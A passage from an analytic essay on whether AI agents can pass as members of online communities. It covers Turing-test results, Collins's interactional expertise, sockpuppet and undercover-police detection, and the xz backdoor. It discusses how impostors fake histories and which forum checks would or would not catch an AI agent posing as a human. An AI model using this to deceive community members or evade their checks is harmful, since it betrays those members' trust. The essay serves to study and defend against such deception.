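Temtsin and colleagues suggest that models have passed in other studies because of short time limits, but their own data give this little support. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, although judges gave only one wrong verdict in the machine games, so the data could hardly have shown an effect. Judges also identified the machine in the few games that ended within five minutes. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people read whole discussions between simulated users, likewise found no significant effect of length.

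The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. The researchers told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at their university but to answer in formal language, nearly the opposite of the slangy persona that worked in the San Diego experiment. GPT-4o, a slightly newer model, also did badly in that experiment without a persona. If so, both experiments fit the same pattern, in which models from 2023 and 2024 failed unless someone told them in some detail how to come across as human.

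### Turing tests with newer models

Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models, and that it may take several more generations of models before a test as careful as theirs is worth repeating. A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, has already done much better without a time limit. *Cultural Competence in Context*, the Finnish test in which judges did no better than chance, used it in May 2026 in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

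The researchers described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, asked it to propose instructions for a convincing imitator, and used those instructions as its persona, adding only a target length for each answer. The model could evidently work out for itself how to seem human, which Bergen had doubted earlier models could do. An impostor may therefore no longer need a skilled person to write its persona, at least for a role as broad as "ordinary Finn".

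The judges' reasons suggest that the cues that expose human impostors are unreliable for detecting AI agents. Language was consistently the most accurate basis for a verdict in earlier imitation games with human pretenders, but it was the least accurate in the Finnish games. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, or for known weaknesses of language models.

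The software helped ChatGPT 5.2 by telling it how long the human's answer was so that it could write about as much. This removed a cue that judges might otherwise have used. Participants also had to answer another judge's questions while judging, which probably made it harder to concentrate. Still, the model passed even though the judges could ask whatever they wanted for as long as they wanted. The judges were Finns, so they count as insiders if the community is all of Finland.

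The case for this view is stronger because these experiments tested older models. The oldest model failed most clearly, and even ChatGPT 5.2 is no longer among the strongest. Newer models may well not have the limits that older ones showed in written conversation.

Passing as human was harder in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listened to spoken dialogues and judged whether each speaker was human. They judged human speakers to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. None of the eleven voice systems, most of them built on models from 2024 and 2025, was judged human more than 38% of the time in either language. Those systems would have had trouble passing in a community that meets on voice chat, even if the same models could pass in its text channels.

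### Passing among people who know you

Most of these judges did not know the people they questioned, but the regulars of a small forum know each other. *Who are you?* tested a program on the friends and colleagues of one of its authors. The program ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and drew on the author's personality test, a short autobiography and 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations. In each of 20 ten-minute games, a friend or colleague chatted with the author and the program together and had to say which was really him, and 13 of the 20 answers were correct.

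Guessing would produce ten right answers on average, so the friends may have been guessing. But with so few games, their true success rate could be from about 43% to 82%. In another ten games, the program competed against a friend who was also imitating the author, and judges preferred the program in seven. The game is also hard when only humans play, since judges in groups of three friends picked the right person in only 17 of 30 games.

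The rules partly explain this. Players had to stick to a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask questions that only a friend could answer. So the program kept up a ten-minute conversation without having to withstand real questioning by people who knew the man.

The same paper describes a related experiment, the Individual Turing Test, which also used about a decade of a volunteer's private messages. Acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The models failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers, who, like regulars judging a newcomer, had no shared past to check the replies against.

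## The view that only taking part makes an insider

Acquaintances are harder to fool than strangers because they share a past with the person. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks communities have a similar advantage over outsiders. In his view, a language model can read everything a group has written and still lack much of what its members know, because they learned it by taking part. The argument below is put together from several of his works.

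1. Much of what a group knows never gets into writing.
2. People learn it by spending time with members and talking to them.
3. A language model learns from text and has no part in those conversations.
4. Insiders should therefore be able to catch a model by asking about what the text leaves out.

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins distinguishes groups from sets of people. People with brown hair are a set, and anyone can pretend to be one by lying. Physicists who study gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, are a group, because joining them means acquiring *tacit knowledge*, which people rely on without spelling it out. Someone who falsely claims to be one of these physicists has to answer questions that draw on this knowledge, and a member chooses the questions.

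Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept one wire short, which was essential. People could follow the habit without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation was published only later.

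### Talking like a physicist without doing physics

Collins began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He found that he could hold technical conversations with them, although he could not do their calculations or help build their instruments. He called this ability *interactional expertise*. The physicists themselves have *contributory expertise*, which is the ability to do the work.

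Passing as an insider takes more than a good vocabulary. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the big detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could bring in new noise, though he considered such noise a chore and not a fundamental problem.

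Collins and Evans conclude that a person can learn to understand a practice through talk alone. The boldest form of their claim, the *strong interactional hypothesis*, is that someone with enough interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. For example, someone who had always used a wheelchair could in principle understand tennis as well as a lifelong player by talking at length with players.

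The idea came partly from an old dispute about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat that she had learned through conversation, but he still thought that computers could not be intelligent. His reason was that they could not join a society and learn from it as she had, not that they lacked hands or eyes.

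### How the imitation game works

Collins and Evans tested these ideas with the imitation game, in which a judge questions a pretender and a real member of the judge's own group. The three sit apart and communicate by text. The judge then decides which one is the real member and reports how confident they are and why.

The researchers ran two versions of their game with blind people. In the *identify* condition, the judge and the honest player were blind and a sighted person pretended to be blind. The researchers expected these judges to identify the pretender. In the *chance* condition, the judge and the honest player were sighted and a blind person pretended to be sighted. Here they expected the judges to do no better than chance.

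They made these predictions because blind people spend their whole lives hearing sighted people talk about what they see, while most sighted people seldom hear blind people talk about being blind. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, reports success rates of 86% for blind people posing as sighted and 13% for sighted people posing as blind. The games had few participants, but the gap is large.

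Colour-blind people also grow up surrounded by talk of something they can't fully perceive. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges who talked with them about colour could not tell them from people with normal colour vision. The theory predicts that people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, should be bad at faking it, because most people lack it and rarely hear those who have it discuss it. Collins implies that they were bad at it.

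It is not always clear which group has been listening to the other. In later games in South Africa, white people understood Black people much better than the reverse. White South Africans are a small minority, which fits the pattern of the blind and the sighted, but other researchers had argued that in the United States the Black minority understood the white majority better. Collins suspected that changing power relations played a part.

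### Collins poses as a physicist

Collins also took the test. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and a go-between emailed them to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

The rules made this easier. They excluded mathematical questions, and nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The researchers also edited out obvious stylistic clues, and the nine judges could not ask follow-up questions. A suspicious forum member faces none of these restrictions.

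By 2015 Collins had been going to only about one physics meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much he had forgotten. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a second test, with eight new questions. This time other people answered too, and markers gave each anonymous answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
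|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers' score is the most interesting result for AI. The best of them had relied on seminars, papers read for committees, popular science articles and some knowledge from a neighbouring field, which was not enough to convince the specialists. Collins had much less scientific training but had spent years talking with the specialists, and he did nearly as well as a real one. But there were only three astronomers, and none had read the entire literature, as a model more or less can. The social scientists who were new to the subject could hardly tell anyone apart.

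One of Collins's mistakes suggests that reading the literature can sometimes keep someone better informed than old friendships with physicists. He thought the main reason to build a detector underground was to escape the gravitational pull of air moving in the wind. The physicists had since decided that faint ripples in the ground were the more serious problem. Collins blames his loss of contact with them, but he also quotes the newer view from an article published in 2011, so a model trained on the literature could have got this right.

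Collins could not look up whom to take seriously. He counted 45 writers among the emails from the first two days after LIGO picked up its first gravitational wave, and he roughly knew 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. When he told one physicist that somebody's argument seemed very weird, the physicist replied that it was perhaps less weird considering whose it was. Collins had the whole exchange in writing and still missed the point because he did not know the person. He thinks a short conversation can fix a technical gap, but getting to know a community's people takes years.

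### The same game without questions

The street-crossing experiment of Arsal and colleagues was a modified imitation game. In it, 221 judges assessed 32 descriptions by eight blind and eight sighted people, and half of the descriptions were fake. The judges included 39 sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people how to get around and had done so for 13 years on average. The table shows each group's *d′*, which is zero for judges who cannot tell real from fake.

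| Judges | Number | Sighted people posing as blind | Blind people posing as sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 46 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 39 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 136 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

If half the descriptions are fake, a judge with no leaning either way will be right about 68% of the time with a *d′* of 0.94, and about 59% of the time with a *d′* of 0.44. Blind judges were clearly better than ordinary sighted judges at spotting people who only pretended to be blind. This directly compares insiders with strangers on words alone, with no accent to go by.

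The specialists' result fits Collins's view less well. They talk to blind people for a living, so they should have been much better than other sighted people at telling who was really blind. They scored higher, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Perhaps giving blind people lessons in crossing streets teaches a specialist less about blindness than living among them would. The experiment also tested the specialists only as judges, so they might still have done well as pretenders.

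Sighted judges also caught the blind pretenders more often than chance, contrary to what Collins and Evans had found. Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus may have had a point, and that someone who has never seen cannot describe seeing in a fully convincing way, however much they have heard about it. If so, the strong interactional hypothesis is false, at least for sight. A model has never seen a street either, but it was trained on many descriptions by people who have, so it is unclear whether this result counts for or against a model's ability to pass as an insider.

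The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter. The modified game allowed no follow-up questions, which should have helped the pretenders. All the blind participants described the crossing honestly before they faked it, while the sighted participants faked it first, and this order may have affected how good the fakes were. Length may also have helped the judges, since genuine descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations averaged 184.

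### The paper that nobody wanted to read

Collins and Thorne apply the argument directly to language models. Their main example comes from a survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One respondent called the paper professionally done, but none of them wanted to pursue it.

The respondents' reasons had little to do with the paper's equations. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little in science, and the journal and the paper drew heavily on the same small circle of writers. The style seemed off, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity, a debate that physicists consider long settled. Two respondents acknowledged a small risk of missing a real discovery. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists acquire this sort of judgement mostly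 from conversation in small groups, which language models don't take part in.

Physicists had ignored a 1996 paper by Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field whose claims they no longer believed. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. Almost twenty years later, the paper still passed the automatic screening of the server where physicists post new papers. It also looked like respectable physics to most human outsiders.

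But several of the physicists' reasons are available in writing. Anyone can look up an author's record, count citations or find out what became of attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from patterns in the text, but they reply that physicists would not want to rely on such patterns, because a filter built on them would also reject every radical new idea. That is a good reason not to let a model run a physics journal, but an impostor only has to give the same answer as a physicist. Collins and Thorne do not report asking any model about the paper, so this example shows how physicists judge but not whether a model would judge differently.

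### Goats after the apocalypse

They did test models on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game show contestant picks one of three boxes. One holds a car and the other two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to show a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three, because the first choice is right only one time in three.

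In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching, as if the contestant could not see the car. A year or so later, models were getting this version right. Collins and Thorne think people had discussed it online by then, or developers had corrected the answer by hand.

In late April 2025 they therefore wrote a new version, in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, advised switching to get the car. All ten people who gave usable answers considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. In that case it is better not to switch, since the first box holds a goat two times out of three.

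The contrast is striking, but the human sample was small and selected by the researchers, who received 14 answers and discarded two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. The models were from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

A bigger problem is that the puzzle does not test unwritten knowledge. Plenty of texts mention that goats give milk and that cars need petrol. The models had presumably read this and failed to use it. Collins and Thorne discuss a likely cause they call *overshadowing*, in which a model gives the famous answer to a changed version of a problem because so much has been written about the original. An insider might catch some models with a twist on a familiar topic, but this would work because the model overlooked the change, and it would not show that the model had missed the group's conversations.

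One of Collins and Thorne's own observations also fits poorly with their explanation. Collins tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit they don't know how. Unless somebody had already published this variation, the model had done more than absorb a written answer.

### Which communities the argument fits

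Collins's experiments partly support the case that machines can pass as insiders. If he could pass as a physicist without ever doing physics, an AI agent doesn't need to have restored a boat to pass as a boat restorer, but it does need to have learned from how restorers talk. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists so that it could learn from their speech as Collins did. They object that it would still lack a general training in physics, but Collins also lacked that training when he passed.

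The argument is weakest for online forums. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as conversation, but only between people who have already got to know each other face to face. Many forum members never meet. They become insiders by reading posts, writing their own and seeing how others react, and an agent can do all of these things. If text left out most of what matters in such a group, its human members would be outsiders too.

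A forum's public posts still don't contain everything. Regulars may also talk in private messages, in voice chats and in person, and moderators usually discuss problem members privately. They may learn this way why two people stopped speaking, or that one respected member's advice on engines is best ignored. Collins's trouble with the physicists' emails suggests that this knowledge of people is the hardest to get from reading. Even so, a public archive shows who argues with whom and whose advice others follow, so an agent could work out some of it.

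The unwritten part also keeps changing. Collins and Thorne expected models to solve their apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, once people wrote about it or developers intervened. But they expect new gaps to keep opening, because people talk about new things before they write about them. How long a gap lasts is harder to predict. In 2016 Collins called fluent speech by computers a distant dream, and ten years later he and Thorne wrote that it had arrived or was about to.

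The argument is therefore most convincing for small, closed groups that communicate mostly by speaking and care a great deal about who said what, such as research teams and criminal gangs. It is least convincing for a large public forum with a long archive, such as r/ChangeMyView.

Finnish judges could not tell ChatGPT 5.2 from their compatriots, but that result does not refute this view, because Finns have written a vast amount about being Finnish. A proper test would be an imitation game in which members of a small, talkative group can ask a current model anything they like. It should also include two kinds of human pretender: people who have only read what the group has written, and people who have spent years talking with its members. If Collins is right, the model should do no better than the readers and clearly worse than the talkers, and members should catch it with questions about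 things nobody wrote down. If it does as well as the talkers, a model can pass in such a group without having taken part.

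## The view that conduct and connections expose impostors

On a third view, impostors who talk exactly like members still give themselves away by what they do, whom they know and what others can check about their past. Impostors choose their own words, but they have little control over a birth register, a relative's memory or a website's connection logs. If this view is right, an AI agent that has mastered a community's language must still fake a member's conduct, connections and history, which is harder. All the evidence for this view is about humans.

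### Several accounts with one owner

The largest body of data comes from the comment sections of nine websites, including CNN, Fox News and The A.V. Club. For *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) obtained the complete record from Disqus, which hosted the comments. It covered 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts, each with an anonymised IP address, which identifies the internet connection used. The researchers counted two accounts as sockpuppets if, in each of at least three discussions, both had posted from the same address within 15 minutes of each other. They left out the most heavily shared addresses, since a whole office or country may use one. They found 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups.

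They then compared sockpuppets with ordinary users who posted about as much in the same discussions. The last two rows of the table compare pairs of accounts that share an owner with random pairs of ordinary users.

| Measure | Sockpuppets | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Posts that are replies | 65% | 51% |
| Posts that other users reported | 5% | 2.6% |
| Posts that moderators deleted | 11% | 8% |
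| Threads in which both accounts posted | 6.57 | 0.33 |
| Votes on each other's posts | 9.35 | 0.40 |

How paired accounts interacted with each other differed enormously, although the writing hardly did. Readers sometimes noticed this too. After one account praised a blog as possibly the best ever and another replied with thanks, a third user told the writer to quit talking to himself.

The researchers also trained a classifier and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.68 at identifying whether a single account was a sockpuppet. Given one known sockpuppet, it scored 0.91 at picking which of two other accounts had the same owner, and 0.86 using activity alone.

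That success was partly due to how the researchers selected the pairs. They chose accounts that posted in the same discussions at nearly the same time, so activity would be expected to identify them. The mutual voting is better evidence because the researchers did not use votes to select the pairs. Also, not all of the owners were impostors. In about 30% of the groups that the researchers sorted by name, the accounts had almost identical names, so their owners were probably not hiding anything.

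The display names of an owner's accounts were 25% more alike than those of random pairs, but the email addresses, which only administrators could see, were 50% more alike. This suggests that people take more care to disguise the traces they expect others to look at, which fits the view well.

Wikipedia's volunteers compare public behaviour and private IP records by hand. According to *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013), an editor who suspects sockpuppetry files a request with evidence such as the accounts' creation dates, their editing times, their votes in disputes and the articles they both edit. An administrator reviews the evidence and can call in a "check user", a more trusted editor who can see IP addresses. Check users step in only after others have collected strong behavioural evidence, and the IP records may then confirm or undermine the suspicion.

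Writing style alone does less well. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, collected 23,610 of these investigations and used more than half of them. For each case, they gave their program the short notes that the busiest account had attached to its edits, along with the article titles, and used it to look for edits by the same owner's other accounts. It found 71% of them, but only 69% of the edits it flagged were the owner's. Edit notes are very short and almost a quarter of the edits had none, so a program with longer texts might do better. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their program cannot replace human investigators. They did not test it on sockpuppets whose owner writes with a language model.

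### Undercover police in activist groups

From 1968 until at least 2010, British police officers joined political groups under false names, often for years. The Week's *Spy cops inquiry* reports that a public inquiry is investigating 139 officers. Many belonged to the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police.

One of them, Richard Clark, called himself Rick Gibson. In 1975 he helped found a branch of the Troops Out Movement, which wanted British soldiers to leave Northern Ireland, and became its secretary. Richard Chessum, who founded the branch with him, thought that Gibson had a poor understanding of the politics he professed. But according to the Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023), activists accepted him because he stayed out of factional quarrels and was a willing and enthusiastic secretary. He later became the movement's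 London organiser.

Gibson then tried to join Big Flame, a small socialist group. According to Powerbase's *Rick Gibson (alias)*, his lack of a political background made its members suspicious, and they asked about his past. Novara Media's *Spy Cops Inquiry* describes what they did next. Gibson had mentioned a relative in the north-east of England, so they went to see her. Her surname was Gibson, but she had never heard of him. Officers in his squad routinely used the names of dead children, and the members found the birth and death certificates of the child whose name he had taken. In 1976 they waited until he went to the bar of a pub, then spread both certificates on the table. He claimed to be on the run from the police, and his managers withdrew him.

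It is not certain what prompted the search. Another officer told the inquiry that Gibson blamed his exposure on relationships with two women to whom he had given different accounts of his past. In either version, what he said about himself raised suspicion, but the proof came from public records.

Mark Kennedy posed as a climate activist called Mark Stone, but his partner of six years, whom the press calls Lisa, saw the name Mark Kennedy in his passport. LADbible reports that she later visited a friend who was researching his ancestry and asked whether he could look anyone up. According to the BBC's *Undercover police work revealed by phone blunder*, Simon Wellings, who spent four years in the anti-capitalist group Globalise Resistance, accidentally telephoned a member while discussing the activists with other police, and the conversation was recorded. The Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's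 *Official* (2017) says that an officer known as Carlo Neri instinctively stood up for the national anthem.

*The Fifteen Questions we work with* (Salmon and Lubbers, 2015) collects such signs from the undercover officers exposed by then. The authors' organisation, the Undercover Research Group, puts the questions to people who suspect someone in their group. It asks whether anybody has met the person's family, whether their home looks lived in, and whether they have ready money, a vehicle and a job that takes them away for weeks. Officers usually served four or five years, then left abruptly and cut off everyone they knew, often claiming to move abroad or appearing to have a breakdown. Some lacked the skills they claimed, such as Mark Jenner, who said he was a professional joiner but could not fit a kitchen.

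Several of the signs are also things that groups like in a member, so a group that treated generosity as a warning would drive away some of its best members. Officers gave people lifts, bought rounds and were unusually kind. A private spy working for Thames Valley Police likewise supplied animal rights groups with megaphones and technical advice, and often drove their minibus. Statewatch reports that activists excluded him in 2006, after suspicions had built up.

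Nobody has measured how many genuine activists would fit the list, but Salmon and Lubbers acknowledge that some would. They point out that people lose touch with their families for good reasons and that activists often disappear because they are exhausted. They treat a high score as a reason to investigate and strongly discourage people from spreading rumours based on it.

### Vouching and incriminating acts

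Criminals have more to fear from an undercover officer than activists do, and they can't ask a stranger for formal credentials. In *Codes of the Underworld*, Diego Gambetta describes how they rely on vouching, in which someone they already trust introduces the newcomer and takes responsibility for them. The introduction has some credibility because the sponsor will suffer if it turns out badly.

Criminal groups may also demand an act that an undercover officer would not commit. If a police force forbids its officers to take part in serious violence, a newcomer who does so is probably not an officer. Such an act is one of Donath's assessment signals, which are hard to fake. A crime committed in front of others also gives them evidence to use against the newcomer later. An article published by the RCMP, Canada's national police, compares such guarantees to handing over a hostage, because criminals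 otherwise have little reason to trust each other's promises. The method can work at a distance. Gambetta's examples, as The Society Pages summarises them, include paedophiles who might reveal themselves to others online.

Undercover agents have still got past these defences. According to the podcaster Jordan Harbinger, the FBI's Jack Garcia spent nearly three years in New York's Gambino crime family and won its leaders' trust, and his work led to 35 convictions. Michael Malone lasted almost two years in Al Capone's gang in Chicago, according to the Mob Museum's *Top 5 undercover agents who infiltrated the Mob*.

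A test of this kind also fails if the group is wrong about what agents will do. Salmon and Lubbers found that some British activists thought undercover officers would never break the law, sleep with the people they spied on or deny being police when asked directly. Officers regularly did all of these things, so any officer could pass a test based on those beliefs.

### The contributor who did good work

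In October 2021, someone called Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement to xz, a free file-compression program that many Linux computers use. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby. Over the following months, Tan sent more improvements, which were sound. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) documents the surrounding events.

From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list that the project was moving too slowly. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens told him to be aware of his limits and asked why he didn't hand the project over. By the end of the year Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a new version for the first time.

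In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in the program, a secret way for an attacker to run commands on other people's computers. It lasted about five weeks. Andres Freund noticed that logging in to his test machines took more computing power than it should. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a tool for finding memory errors had begun to report some. He traced the problem to xz and posted a public warning on 29 March.

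Neither Tan's English nor anything Tan said about programming led to the discovery. The case therefore supports the claim that language does not expose a capable impostor. Its support for the rest of the view is much less clear. For over two years Tan behaved like an excellent contributor, because the contributions were real. Freund detected the attack rather than the impostor, and he might have missed it if the backdoor had run a little faster.

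The connections looked wrong only afterwards. The journalist Brian Krebs found that many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in lists of addresses leaked from hacked websites. Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to help Tan. Another account, Hans Jansen, contributed code in 2023, vanished, and came back in 2024 to urge Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the new release. Anyone on the mailing list could have searched for the complainers' names in 2022, but volunteers on a compression program don't normally investigate someone who complains about delays.

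### The impostors nobody caught

All of these signs come from impostors who were eventually caught, which biases the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 undercover officers have a stand-in family for friends to meet, and that activists catch 2 of them and 20 of the 50 without one. Then 91% of the caught officers have no family that anyone has met, compared with 50% of all officers. A guide based on the caught officers would make this sign look almost universal, and activists who relied on it would be reassured by the officers who were best prepared.

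The bias may be severe. In January 2017 the Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance referred to 17 known officers, about one in eight of the 139 now under investigation. Research on sockpuppets has a similar gap. Kumar and colleagues could find only owners who used the same internet connection for both accounts, and Raszewski and De Kock started from Wikipedia's list of confirmed cases.

The public inquiry draws on police files as well as exposures, so it also covers officers who went undetected. Its account of 1974 to 1976 follows eight officers individually and mentions exposure by activists only for Gibson. One of the others mastered the intricate ideology of the Workers Revolutionary Party, which kept tight security even at large meetings. The party trusted him enough to send him to spy on the far right. Another learned the International Marxist Group's complicated rules for running its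 internal factions. Salmon and Lubbers list having nothing to say about politics as a sign of an impostor, but that sign would not have exposed either officer.

More evidence may not emerge. The Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance notes that the inquiry has yet to examine the unit that deployed Kennedy. *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026), from the same campaign, says that people the police spied on have boycotted a government consultation on the inquiry's future because they believe the consultation is meant to justify closing the inquiry early.

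These checks are also slow. Kennedy's partner had been with him for six years. Neri was active from 2001 to 2005, and Statewatch's *Another spycop exposed* describes the long search for documents that confirmed his identity only in 2016. According to The Guardian, a woman who had a son with Bob Lambert learned that he had been an undercover officer more than two decades later, when she happened to read about him. An abrupt departure may be one of the most consistent signs, but it comes after the officer has finished the job.

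Impostors can fake conduct and connections as well as language. Lynn Watson, an undercover officer, introduced several boyfriends to her activist friends, probably to make her story more believable. Salmon and Lubbers report that police were looking into "online legends", invented histories on social media. When people tried to infer Jia Tan's location from the time zones recorded with the code, a moderator on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2024) pointed out that time zones can be faked. Impostors also learn from one another's failures. In a closing statement to the Undercover Policing Inquiry (2023), Chessum and two others said that Gibson's exposure was a cautionary tale for the squad for decades.

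Still, faking a past usually takes more effort than faking a vocabulary. Watson needed other people to play her boyfriends, and Tan spent more than two years doing real work. It is unclear how much of that effort an AI agent would need in a community whose members never meet.

### Which checks work in text alone

Many of the checks used on undercover officers are unavailable on an online forum. Members don't see one another's homes, cars or passports, and most have never met another member's family. Big Flame could look Gibson up because he had given a full name, which could be matched with a birthplace. On a forum where everyone uses an invented name, members have no real name to look up, and refusing to give one is normal.

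Searching for traces of an account elsewhere still works, as it did with the xz addresses, but finding none is weaker evidence on a forum, because many real people create a new address or username to discuss an illness or a divorce. An account with no history still deserves a closer look. An old and varied history is some evidence that an account is genuine, although the account may have been sold.

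Patterns of timing, replies and votes carry over best, because text communities record them automatically. Members can see who always defends whom, as the reader of the blog comments did. Usually only moderators or the platform can see IP addresses and similar records. Reddit may have used such records to catch some of the Zurich experiment's accounts.

But these patterns mostly reveal that several accounts have one owner. They are good evidence against somebody who runs fifty agents that praise one another. An agent with a single account has no partner to expose it, and in that situation Kumar and colleagues' classifier was not much better than guessing. Their sockpuppets were also run by people who had to type every post themselves, and there is no reason to assume that an AI agent would use its account the same way.

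Vouching works in text if the sponsor knows the newcomer from somewhere else and would lose standing by being wrong. Otherwise a vouch is no better evidence than any other post, and the xz case shows how easily invented people can supply one. Asking newcomers to incriminate themselves is a poor test for AI agents. A human who confesses to a crime risks prison, but an AI agent has no freedom or family to lose, so its confession gives the group no leverage unless the group can trace the person who runs it.

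Communities that make things can also judge a newcomer's work. Jenner failed this test in a kitchen. A forum of boat restorers could ask for photographs of a hull, although those can be borrowed or generated, and a software project can run the newcomer's code. Members learn from this whether the newcomer is useful, but Tan and Gibson were both useful.

All of these checks also depend on somebody deciding to make them. Gibson probably drew suspicion because what he said showed too little knowledge of politics for a man who held his posts. On Twitter, the women behind #YourSlipIsShowing had odd language to go on as well as missing acquaintances. An agent that talks like a member would give people less reason to start looking. Big Flame told Gibson that it ran security checks on all new members, which may have been an excuse for questioning him. A community that can no longer recognize impostors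 by how they talk would actually have to check every newcomer, including the honest ones.

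## Whether models can master slang, dialect and unwritten rules

How soon communities reach that point depends on how well a language model can talk like a member. If agents already pass, models should match members in vocabulary, dialect and reactions, at least once they have identified the community. If people become insiders only by taking part, models should do well on what members have written down and badly on what members learn from one another, such as how the group will react to news. People who rely on conduct and connections to recognize insiders can accept either result.

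Talking like a member takes at least four skills: understanding the community's words, using them naturally, keeping up as they change, and reacting to events as the community would. Researchers have mostly studied these one at a time, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### Understanding the words

Extremist forums are a hard case because developers usually remove hateful text from training data. De Kock and colleagues asked seven open models, most of them from 2024, to identify words that mark someone as a member of Incels or Stormfront, a task sociologists had already done. The best model, Llama 3.3, scored 80 out of 100 on Incels and 64 on Stormfront, on a measure that penalises both missed words and wrong ones. Without the compounds built on a few recurring syllables, the Incels score fell to 71.

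Llama 3.3 also had to define words, and experts marked its answers. It often failed when it had little context. In one translated post, it interpreted "roping", which means suicide on Incels, as forming romantic relationships. Giving it ten posts that used the word usually fixed the problem. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, found the same with queer slang. They listed 118 terms and collected 1,024 example sentences for 77 of them from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang.

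| Model | Vocabulary | Correct from the word alone | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Incels | 45% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Queer slang | 70% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Queer slang | 64% | 90% |

The models given examples also had fuller instructions, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. But the examples clearly helped with words the models did not know. Claude and Llama 4 Scout both failed to define "lesbotorium" on its own but worked out its meaning when they saw it in a sentence.

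Example posts help less when a community uses coded language. On Stormfront, Llama 3.3 got only 74% of definitions right even with ten example posts, probably because the forum uses many acronyms, and seeing KLASP used as a sign-off doesn't reveal what its letters stand for. Examples can also mislead when they use a term in its ordinary sense. The ten posts containing "apache", a transphobic meme on these forums, were all about actual helicopters.

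All four models Denitto and Savoldi tested scored below a human reference on automatic measures. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the reference score came from comparing a human definition with rewordings of itself. A second person writing a definition from scratch would probably have scored below it too. Denitto and Savoldi's manual scoring is better evidence, though Urban Dictionary sentences may be unusually helpful because people write them to illustrate a word.

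Ordinary forum posts do not seem much harder. In *From Utterances to Networks*, Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) used Reddit comments from communities whose moderators keep a glossary. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model from 2026, scored 93 out of 100 at telling whether a comment used a term in the glossary's sense, and 84 when it had to pick out all such terms from the whole glossary.

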